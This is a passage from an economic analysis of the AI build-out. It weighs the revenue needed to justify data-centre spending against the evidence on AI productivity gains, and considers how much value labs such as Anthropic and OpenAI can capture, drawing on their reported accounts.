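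In a follow-up post, Bernstein and Cummings cite Callum Williams of the Economist, who compared several such estimates. The estimates for 2030 range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in additional AI revenue a year. The consulting firm Bain calculated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*.

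David Cahn of Sequoia Capital uses a much simpler rule. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, he doubles a year's capital expenditure to get the revenue it must earn, because he assumes a combined margin of 50% for the hyperscaler and the company that sells the AI product. The roughly $750 billion that hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 must therefore bring in $1.5 trillion from customers over the life of the equipment. That total includes no return for investors.

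Estimates that start from roughly the same spending plans and assume roughly the same chip lives and margins will come out roughly the same. The agreement that Bernstein and Cummings find striking therefore shows that nobody has made a gross error in the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of whether customers will pay.

The estimates vary much more in how far sales have to grow. In the set that Bernstein and Cummings report, revenue has to reach five or six times its current level by 2030. In their own earlier post, the companies' AI revenue has to rise between 13-fold and 45-fold in six years. Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison with the two labs implies a 37-fold rise by 2032. These estimates differ mainly because the analysts start from different figures for current revenue. The estimate of five or six times implies that the industry already earns around $500 billion a year, nearly double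 what Bernstein and Cummings credit to their six companies since 2024. Each analyst has to decide, for example, how much of Meta's advertising growth to count as AI revenue.

The amount of capital is uncertain too. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* cites estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over the next five years. It argues that people are debating whether demand will justify the total while the total is still in doubt. With the campus's charge and a 50% margin, spending $4 trillion would require about $1.6 trillion a year in sales, and spending $8 trillion would require about $3.1 trillion. The same sales could therefore be too low to justify $8 trillion but well above what $4 trillion requires.

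Cummings thinks that somebody will eventually make trillions of dollars from AI, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline". In this account, the companies need to earn the revenue before their equipment wears out. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In 1900, 5% of American mechanical power was electric, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%. If customers take that long to adopt AI, chips bought in 2026 will wear out first.

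### Reading the plans as a forecast

Wachter and Wachter turn the calculation around. They assume that the companies know what they are doing, and ask how productive AI must become for the spending to make sense. In their model, the output of the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity and α is a fixed number between zero and one that sets how much output depends on capital. A company keeps investing until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its yearly cost. Leaving aside the chance of further jumps in productivity, that happens when

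α (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

where r is the return investors require and δ is the fraction of the capital that wears out each year. The right-hand side is the yearly charge again, in a slightly different form. If it stays the same, then z/K has to stay the same too. A company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must therefore expect 2.7 times the productivity.

The figure of 2.7 comes from the companies' spending plans. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will spend $1,090 billion in 2027. Spending rises about sevenfold, much more than the capital stock, because the companies are trying to close the gap within a few years.

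A single jump of this size would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth in total by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more years in which another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving. That gives one chance in four of no further jump, one in two of a single jump and one in four of two. Across these scenarios, the extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy from 8% to 39%. (The paper's introduction puts growth in the top scenario at about 40 points.)

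The low end matters most to anyone who doubts the spending. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Unless that estimate is far too low, the companies are building far too much to earn a good return.

Wachter and Wachter's method can't show which side is mistaken, because it takes the companies' judgment as given. It assumes that the last dollar invested exactly breaks even, which they call conservative. But if the companies are overspending to take business from one another, as in the BIS model of the investment race, the assumption is not conservative, and the plans imply a smaller jump in productivity than 2.7. Wachter and Wachter also assume that wages and financing adjust without friction. Their result is best read as a statement of what investors have to believe.

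### What a shortfall would show

The required revenue depends on how much builders plan to build, and those plans change. Between September and October, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of it fell by $175 billion a year, even though sales had not risen. According to EconoTimes, his September figures already assume that builders will never complete 227 gigawatts, or about 43%, of the capacity they have announced. Cancelled projects would therefore lower the required revenue only if they exceeded that amount.

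If AI sales on this capacity reached $1.5 trillion a year in 2032 and then stopped growing, the industry would miss the September target by 60%, and whoever financed the last campuses would probably lose a lot of money. Those sales would still support about 74 gigawatts of new capacity at a 10% return, more than the capacity of all the country's data centres today. Customers spending that much would value AI, so the losses would come from building too much capacity.

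They could also stop long before that. Bernstein and Cummings's estimate implies that the money already spent must earn $400 billion to $630 billion a year for six years. That is a demanding target, but around a sixth or less of what the full build-out needs. Most of the trillions in these estimates are needed to cover spending that has not happened yet.

Cutting planned spending gives companies only limited protection, because they can't recover money already spent, even if they leave a campus half finished. It would also slow scaling, since labs with 40% of the planned capacity could not keep increasing training compute at the recent rate for long. So a large shortfall could well end the growth in spending on larger models, the second of the three meanings of failure, while existing models continued to cover their costs.

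Van Nieuwerburgh does not predict a crash. He writes in the paper that strong demand and better models could support the build-out, though he sees serious risks if expectations change. He told IBTimes UK, for its article *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*, that investors in big build-outs often get overexcited and take on too much debt, and that many of the investments then fail. "That doesn't mean these are not important, productive investments," he added.

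## How much users and the economy gain from AI

Customers can pay for AI only out of what they gain from it. The gains start with single tasks, such as drafting a letter or fixing a bug. A firm benefits if the time its staff save leads to more output or lower costs, and the economy benefits if that happens in many firms. Researchers have found large gains on tasks, smaller gains in finished products, and very little so far in company or national accounts.

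### Single tasks

Early trials tested AI on short tasks and found that it helped. The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated people tasks specific to their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that this half took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI.

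In early 2025, METR tried the same thing on real work. Sixteen experienced programmers picked 246 tasks from the to-do lists of software projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random when they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, as the blogger Philipp Dubach recounts.

That result is now out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and collected more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect.

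METR considers even these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and lower pay probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

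People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that their work was worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 as it would have been without AI, and twice as much in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

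### From code to finished software

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their pull requests within a year by using AI. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 of its developers. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

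AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI when they compare each developer with coworkers in the same month. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not started yet, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

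The company's monthly bill for Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer, $856 buys about seven hours of work, so a 5% gain in useful output would cover the bill. Claude Code is excellent value if the extra code is useful, but He and colleagues did not measure its usefulness.

The study measured some of the side effects. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, with AI tools taking over much of the reviewing. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, though that measure misses many kinds of defect. The gains were concentrated in newer code. In repositories started before 2022, pull requests rose by only about 12%, which could have been chance. The company was also a favourable case,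 since it was keen on AI and set no limit on its use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains into later stages of software production by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The three kinds of tool were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

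| What developers produced | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a version packaged for people to use, so it is the measure closest to what a customer would pay for. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes. In their model, output at each stage depends on the work that arrives from the previous stage and on human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, output is

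Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where X is the work arriving and H is the human effort. Suppose both start at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of X raises it by only 26%. Faster code-writing soon stops helping unless AI also takes over some of the later stages, as it did with reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied.

Customers may not want the additional software either. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were launching more new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves.

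### What firms report

Firms have to use AI before it can raise their profits. The U.S. Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, rising to about 10% by late 2025.

In November 2025 the Bureau changed its question to ask about AI use "in any business function", so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails now counts as a user. Measured adoption jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. Only figures from after the change can show whether use is still growing. Those figures ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The latest, from October 2026, put use among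 firms with at least 250 employees at 40.7%, averaged over six surveys, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

AI use has risen steadily in firms of every size since the question changed. This is evidence against the concern raised in late 2025 by Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, which used the old question to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%, and called demand surprisingly flimsy.

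Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people. Most American businesses are tiny, and tiny businesses use AI least. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share using AI in the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% said their firms used AI (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, *Firm Data on AI*, 2026).

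But about nine in ten of those executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap in mid-2026, in a survey of 1,719 people. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents considered themselves more productive with AI, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. That second share was 39% a year earlier (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), so it did not rise even though the share of organisations using AI at scale grew from 38% to 44%.

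The survey gives little sign that benefits grew within the firms that already had some, which a flat share of firms could hide. The share of respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI, and call the effect significant, also stayed at about 6%. All of these figures depend on respondents' beliefs about their employers, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge the effect of AI even on their own work.

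Employers don't benefit from all the time AI saves. In a survey of workers at small American businesses, covered in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 59% of those who used AI said they spent the saved time on more or better work. But 28% said they used it to avoid overtime, and 23% said they took breaks or did personal tasks. Getting home an hour earlier is valuable to an employee, but it doesn't give her employer money to pay for AI.

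Firms may also save money in ways that make AI look less productive than it is. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI. App stores don't record those programs, and the vendor's lost sale appears in the statistics as lower revenue.

### Adding up the economy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu calculates the low estimate that Wachter and Wachter contrast with the companies' spending plans. If firms cut the cost of some tasks, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. He builds the estimate in four steps.

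1. AI could do or help with about 20% of the economy's tasks.
2. Within ten years, it would be profitable to use it for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27% on average, a figure he takes from Noy and Zhang's trial and one in customer support.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of what the tasks cost, so their total cost would fall by about 15%.

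Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to less than 0.55%, because the tasks in the trials were easier to learn than many of those AI would have to do next.

People who expect larger gains usually accept Acemoglu's formula but dispute its inputs, especially the 23% in the second step. That figure comes from a study of computer vision, and firms may find it profitable to use language models for many more tasks. Alexander Arnon of the University of Pennsylvania expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, according to Wells. In Acemoglu's formula, a 1.5% gain would require AI to affect about 10% of all tasks, roughly twice his figure. If firms used AI for every task he considers exposed to it, the gain would be about 3%.

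AI would produce larger gains if it could do many more kinds of work, or save much more on each task, than the chatbots of 2023. Gains could also come from new products and discoveries, which the formula leaves out because it counts only savings on work people already do. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for the AI he had evidence about, but a poor guide to the value of a much better model.

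The estimates are easier to compare with the cost of the build-out in dollars. American GDP is about $31 trillion a year.

| Source of the estimate | Gain | Value per year at today's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.55% over ten years | Under $170 billion |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | 1.4% over the next three years | $430 billion |
| Arnon | 1.5% by 2035 | $460 billion |
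| Lowest gain implied by the hyperscalers' spending plans (Wachter and Wachter) | 5% by 2030 | $1.6 trillion |

Bernstein and Cummings's estimates imply that the money already spent on AI requires sales of $400 billion to $630 billion a year. Executives expect a gain of about the same size, so AI companies would have to collect almost all of it. If customers in the rest of the world gained at the same rate, each figure in the table would be roughly four times as large, but the first three would still fall well short of the $3.7 trillion a year that Van Nieuwerburgh's full build-out requires. The table is crude because it leaves out most of what people gain from AI in their private lives, but the shortfall is very large.

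Official statistics offer some encouragement. American labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, sees this as a sign that AI investments may be starting to pay off. If AI caused the whole acceleration, it added more in one year than Acemoglu expects in ten. (The comparison flatters AI somewhat, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment.)

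But the acceleration in productivity does not clearly follow the use of AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were responsible, the gap in growth should have widened after firms began to use it.

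GDP also rises when companies build data centres, whether or not anyone benefits from them later, so this growth isn't evidence that the spending was worthwhile. The Observer cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues find that the boost is smaller than the headline spending suggests, because the United States imports much of the hardware.

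### Benefits and costs outside the accounts

Some benefits of AI have no price. If a free chatbot helps someone understand a letter from her hospital, GDP hardly changes. GDP statistics can also omit benefits that people pay for. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to write twice as many contracts at half the price each, its revenue stays the same, and its output appears unchanged unless statisticians correct for the lower price.

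Mathematics is an extreme case, because a new theorem may help researchers for decades and earn its author nothing. People can also check a model's mathematical results, and early claims needed checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

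In January 2026, people used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, to produce a new proof for another problem on the list, number 728. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is stronger than a referee's reading, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Experts have to check proofs written in ordinary prose, and they can't read as fast as models write, which is much the same bottleneck as in reviewing code.

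These benefits are real, but they don't show that the total is large. They also bring in no money for data centres unless somebody finds a way to charge for them. If most of AI's value turned out to be of this kind, AI would be useful but lose money, like the bus line.

Other people bear some of the costs. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, compared American counties with and without data centres. To avoid mistaking existing growth for an effect of data centres, they relied on older geography, namely where the terrain made long cable routes cheap and where builders could connect to the fibre network. They found that data centres raise local employment and wages, but also house prices, public utilities' water withdrawals and, after some years, electricity prices.

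The strain is clearest in Virginia, where data centres used more than a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023, according to Wells. AI companies have also outbid other buyers for memory chips, which affects anyone who buys a phone, a car or a television. Consumer prices for these chips recently rose by more than 170% in a year, and Micron, a large manufacturer, decided to stop selling to consumers.

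A higher price mostly moves money from buyers to sellers, so most of the increase is not a loss to society. Society loses what people would otherwise have made or done with the chips and electricity. This loss is hard to observe because it consists of phones that nobody built and factories that never opened. Society also loses the work that people hired for AI would otherwise have done. Wells cites researchers in Denmark and France who found that leading young AI scientists were moving from universities to companies, where they did less novel exploratory work.

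Some workers lose as well. By November 2025, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to experienced workers. An employer's saving on wages counts as a gain in Acemoglu's formula, but part of that saving is income lost by graduates who can't find a first job. The dollar figures in the table above don't include these losses.

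### The lag argument

Optimists reply that big technologies always take time, and their favourite example is electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced only the engine with a big electric motor, and they gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That change required new buildings and new habits, and it took a generation of managers.

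Brynjolfsson argues that firms adopting AI are now in the early part of what he calls the productivity J-curve, when measured productivity falls before it rises. For every dollar they invest in equipment and software, he expects them to put $9 or $10 into training and reorganisation, most of which statisticians don't count as output. Suppose five of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning how it works. Its measured productivity falls by 5% that year, even though it is building something valuable. If the new system works, productivity later rises above its starting point.

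Programming fits this account fairly well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output was about 1.5 times its original level three months after they started using AI, and about twice its original level after nine months. Better tools also helped. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. The gain in releases is still a small fraction of the gain in code, but it has tripled within a few years.

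The argument needs evidence that firms elsewhere are making the hidden investments. In the survey reported by MHL News, only about one in ten workers at small businesses said they had been offered formal AI training. In another survey, of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). This could mean that most of the gains are still to come, or that many owners have looked at the cost of reorganising and decided against it.

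Without a deadline, the lag argument can explain any disappointing result, so its supporters should say what would change their minds. It would count against the argument if firms that reorganise around AI still see no profit from it a few years later, or if productivity in the most exposed industries does not rise faster than in other industries as use deepens. The McKinsey figures are a mild warning about profits, since more organisations used AI at scale in 2026 but no larger share of them reported earnings from it, though one year is too short to settle much.

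The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% by early 2029. Firms have predicted fairly well whether they will use AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and adoption matched that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). They are worse at predicting its effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year as later reported that it had.

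The evidence so far best supports the view that AI's economic value is low but may be rising. In programming, there is a good case that the value takes time to appear, because the gains reach finished products and grow with experience and better tools. In the rest of the economy, later gains are mostly a forecast. AI surely creates some value that goes unmeasured, but nobody has shown that it is large enough to close the gap between the measured value and the cost of the data centres. If the executives are right, the gains should be visible in ordinary productivity statistics before the decade ends.

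## How much of the value AI companies collect

Even if AI turns out to be worth trillions of dollars a year, the companies selling it may keep little of that as profit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. They captured around 7% at first, then lost roughly a fifth of their extra profit each year as competitors caught up. Buyers got most of the rest through lower prices.

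The 2.2% includes only profit above the normal return on capital. An industry can pass nearly all the gains to its customers and still pay lenders and shareholders a normal return, so Nordhaus's estimate doesn't imply that AI companies will lose money. But the investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 presumably hoped for more than a normal return.

Chatbots seem to fit the pattern. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the sellers' revenue at about $7 billion.

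The $97 billion is far more than sellers could charge. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the question was about losing every chatbot at once. Someone who would want $98 to give up all of them might want nothing to give up ChatGPT alone, since Claude and Gemini would do the same job. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million pay.

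### Why prices fall

The programmer's AI assistant saves her $300 worth of work a month and costs the lab $25 to provide. If there were no other assistant, the lab could charge her almost $300. But if a rival offered one that saved her $280 and also cost $25 to provide, the rival could cut its price to $25, and the first lab couldn't charge more than $45 without losing her. If the rival caught up completely, both prices would end up near $25. She would be about $275 a month better off than with no assistant, and both labs would earn almost nothing towards training their next models.

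Rivals catch up quickly because matching an old model keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected past prices for running models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. The paper attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. A lab that kept selling the same model at the same price would therefore be charging five to ten times the going rate after a year.

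Open-weight models make this worse for the labs. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the frontier by about three months on average, though the lag may be longer in everyday work than on tests. Companies that sell access to these models don't have to recover the cost of training them. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies now sell access to it, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi. Large firms such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open models, according to econjared.

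*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and Neil Thompson, goes further and argues that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the richest labs. The refitted Chinchilla formula, in which the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to the 0.18 power of compute, shows why. Suppose a rich lab always has 100 times as much compute as a poor one.

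| | Poor lab's loss above the floor | Rich lab's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor lab uses as much compute as Chinchilla | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Both labs use 1,000 times more | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.026 |

The rich lab still has 100 times the compute, but its lead has shrunk by about 70%. Increasing its compute faster than the poor lab does would not preserve that lead for long, because the lead can never exceed the poor lab's distance from the floor.

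The argument is sound for loss, but a shrinking gap in loss could still be worth a lot of money, because slightly fewer errors per step let an agent finish far more long jobs. The argument also depends on both labs learning to predict the same kind of text, whereas frontier labs increasingly train models on tasks and feedback that others may not have. The argument applies best to routine work, such as summarising a report, where an older model is already good enough. The Week notes that most customers don't need the most sophisticated models, which leaves the labs with fewer customers to charge a premium.

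Some of today's low prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) claims that the cheapest models sell for less than they cost to run and that private credit covers the difference. If so, prices could rise when lenders stop covering the losses.

### What protects revenue

Price cuts have so far done Anthropic little harm. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is around 3% of what it would otherwise have earned.

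This is compatible with prices falling five- to tenfold a year, because that figure is for a fixed capability and Anthropic's customers keep moving to better models. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. A lab can avoid most of the fall in prices by always having a better model to sell, but then it has to keep paying for research.

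A price cut can also attract enough new use to make up for the lost revenue. If a lab cuts its price by 40%, usage has to rise by two-thirds to keep revenue the same. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic cites a model whose price it cut in November 2025. Revenue growth rose from 48% in that quarter to 132% in the next, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was quickly becoming popular at about the same time, so the price cut may explain only a small part of the increase.

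Growth has since slowed sharply. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew by 88% in February 2026 and by 4% in September. Growth of 4% a month amounts to 60% a year, which would be excellent for almost any other company, but Anthropic has committed to spending that requires faster growth.

Scarce compute supports prices as well. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*). A lab that can't serve all its customers has little reason to undercut its rivals. But the shortage also raises the lab's costs, and its support for prices will disappear if builders finish the data centres they have planned.

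Business customers are Anthropic's best protection. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%.

Customers are not tied to Anthropic, though. Sacra reports that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future services, less than Anthropic had sold in the previous three months.

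### The labs' accounts

OpenAI's 2025 figures come from leaked audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified them. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
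| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.60 | $1.76 | $0.04 |
| Net loss | $38.5 billion | $42 billion | $104 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. The net result also includes interest and changes in the value of financing, and these changes make the bottom row almost useless as a measure of the business. Both labs had raised money in return for possible future shares. When a lab's valuation rises, the shares it may owe become more valuable, and accountants record a loss even though no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) attributes $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion loss to such changes. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than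 they used.

OpenAI's net loss is even harder to interpret, because it was $60.4 billion before the accountants assigned part of it to other owners. Jacobs writes that the loss would be closer to $8 billion without the adjustment for changed valuations. The leaked accounts don't support that figure, because the operating loss, which excludes the adjustment, was $20.9 billion.

econjared cites the two labs' 2025 losses as evidence of a bubble and points out that, relative to revenue, they were more than double Uber's in 2016. For Anthropic, this comparison is already out of date. It lost $1.7 billion on operations in the first quarter of 2026, made $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers it profitable for the purposes that matter most, and notes that at the end of June it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion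 it had raised. OpenAI may have improved as well, but accounts that end in December 2025 can't show it.

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long-term contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Its preferred "adjusted" margin was 15%, but that also leaves out employees' pay in shares. Most companies would have to replace that pay with cash, so the 15% figure overstates Anthropic's profitability.

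The inference margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, shows whether a lab makes money each time its model answers a question, which none of these other measures does. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, which left 43% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept 85% in the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. Deducting the estimated compute for free users, at most $640 million, would lower this to 81%. Deducting partner fees and marketing instead would lower it to 66%.

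Anthropic therefore isn't selling answers for less than they cost to produce. But its shortage of compute may have raised the margin by limiting how much it could spend on serving customers. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half went to serving them, and most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude.

### Run rates and commitments

Correct figures for Anthropic's revenue can differ by a factor of 17, depending on the period they cover and whether they are annualized. The company booked $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annualized basis. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic had left the October figure blank in its amended prospectus. Other published figures are wrong. The Week at one point gives $16.3 billion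 as revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but that is the figure for the first six.

Reports of Anthropic's spending commitments conflict more seriously. According to the Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), the company plans to spend $518 billion in the coming year, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue. Business Standard's version of the same Reuters report, *Anthropic's IPO filings*, gives the period as "coming years", which is surely what was meant. Both relied on an early draft. The amended prospectus of November 2 gives a total of $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

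Of that total, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The amount due by the end of 2030 is $447.5 billion, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments whose amounts are not fixed, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. From early 2027, Anthropic can cancel a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice, but it can leave most of the other large contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver.

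Anthropic can probably meet its first-year commitments of $69.8 billion, since that is about a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace and it has $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to meet the later commitments, roughly three times its third-quarter pace.

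Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that leases aircraft and has to start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it can fill the seats. A lab turns customers away if it orders too little compute and can go bankrupt if it orders too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

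### Profitable models, unprofitable years

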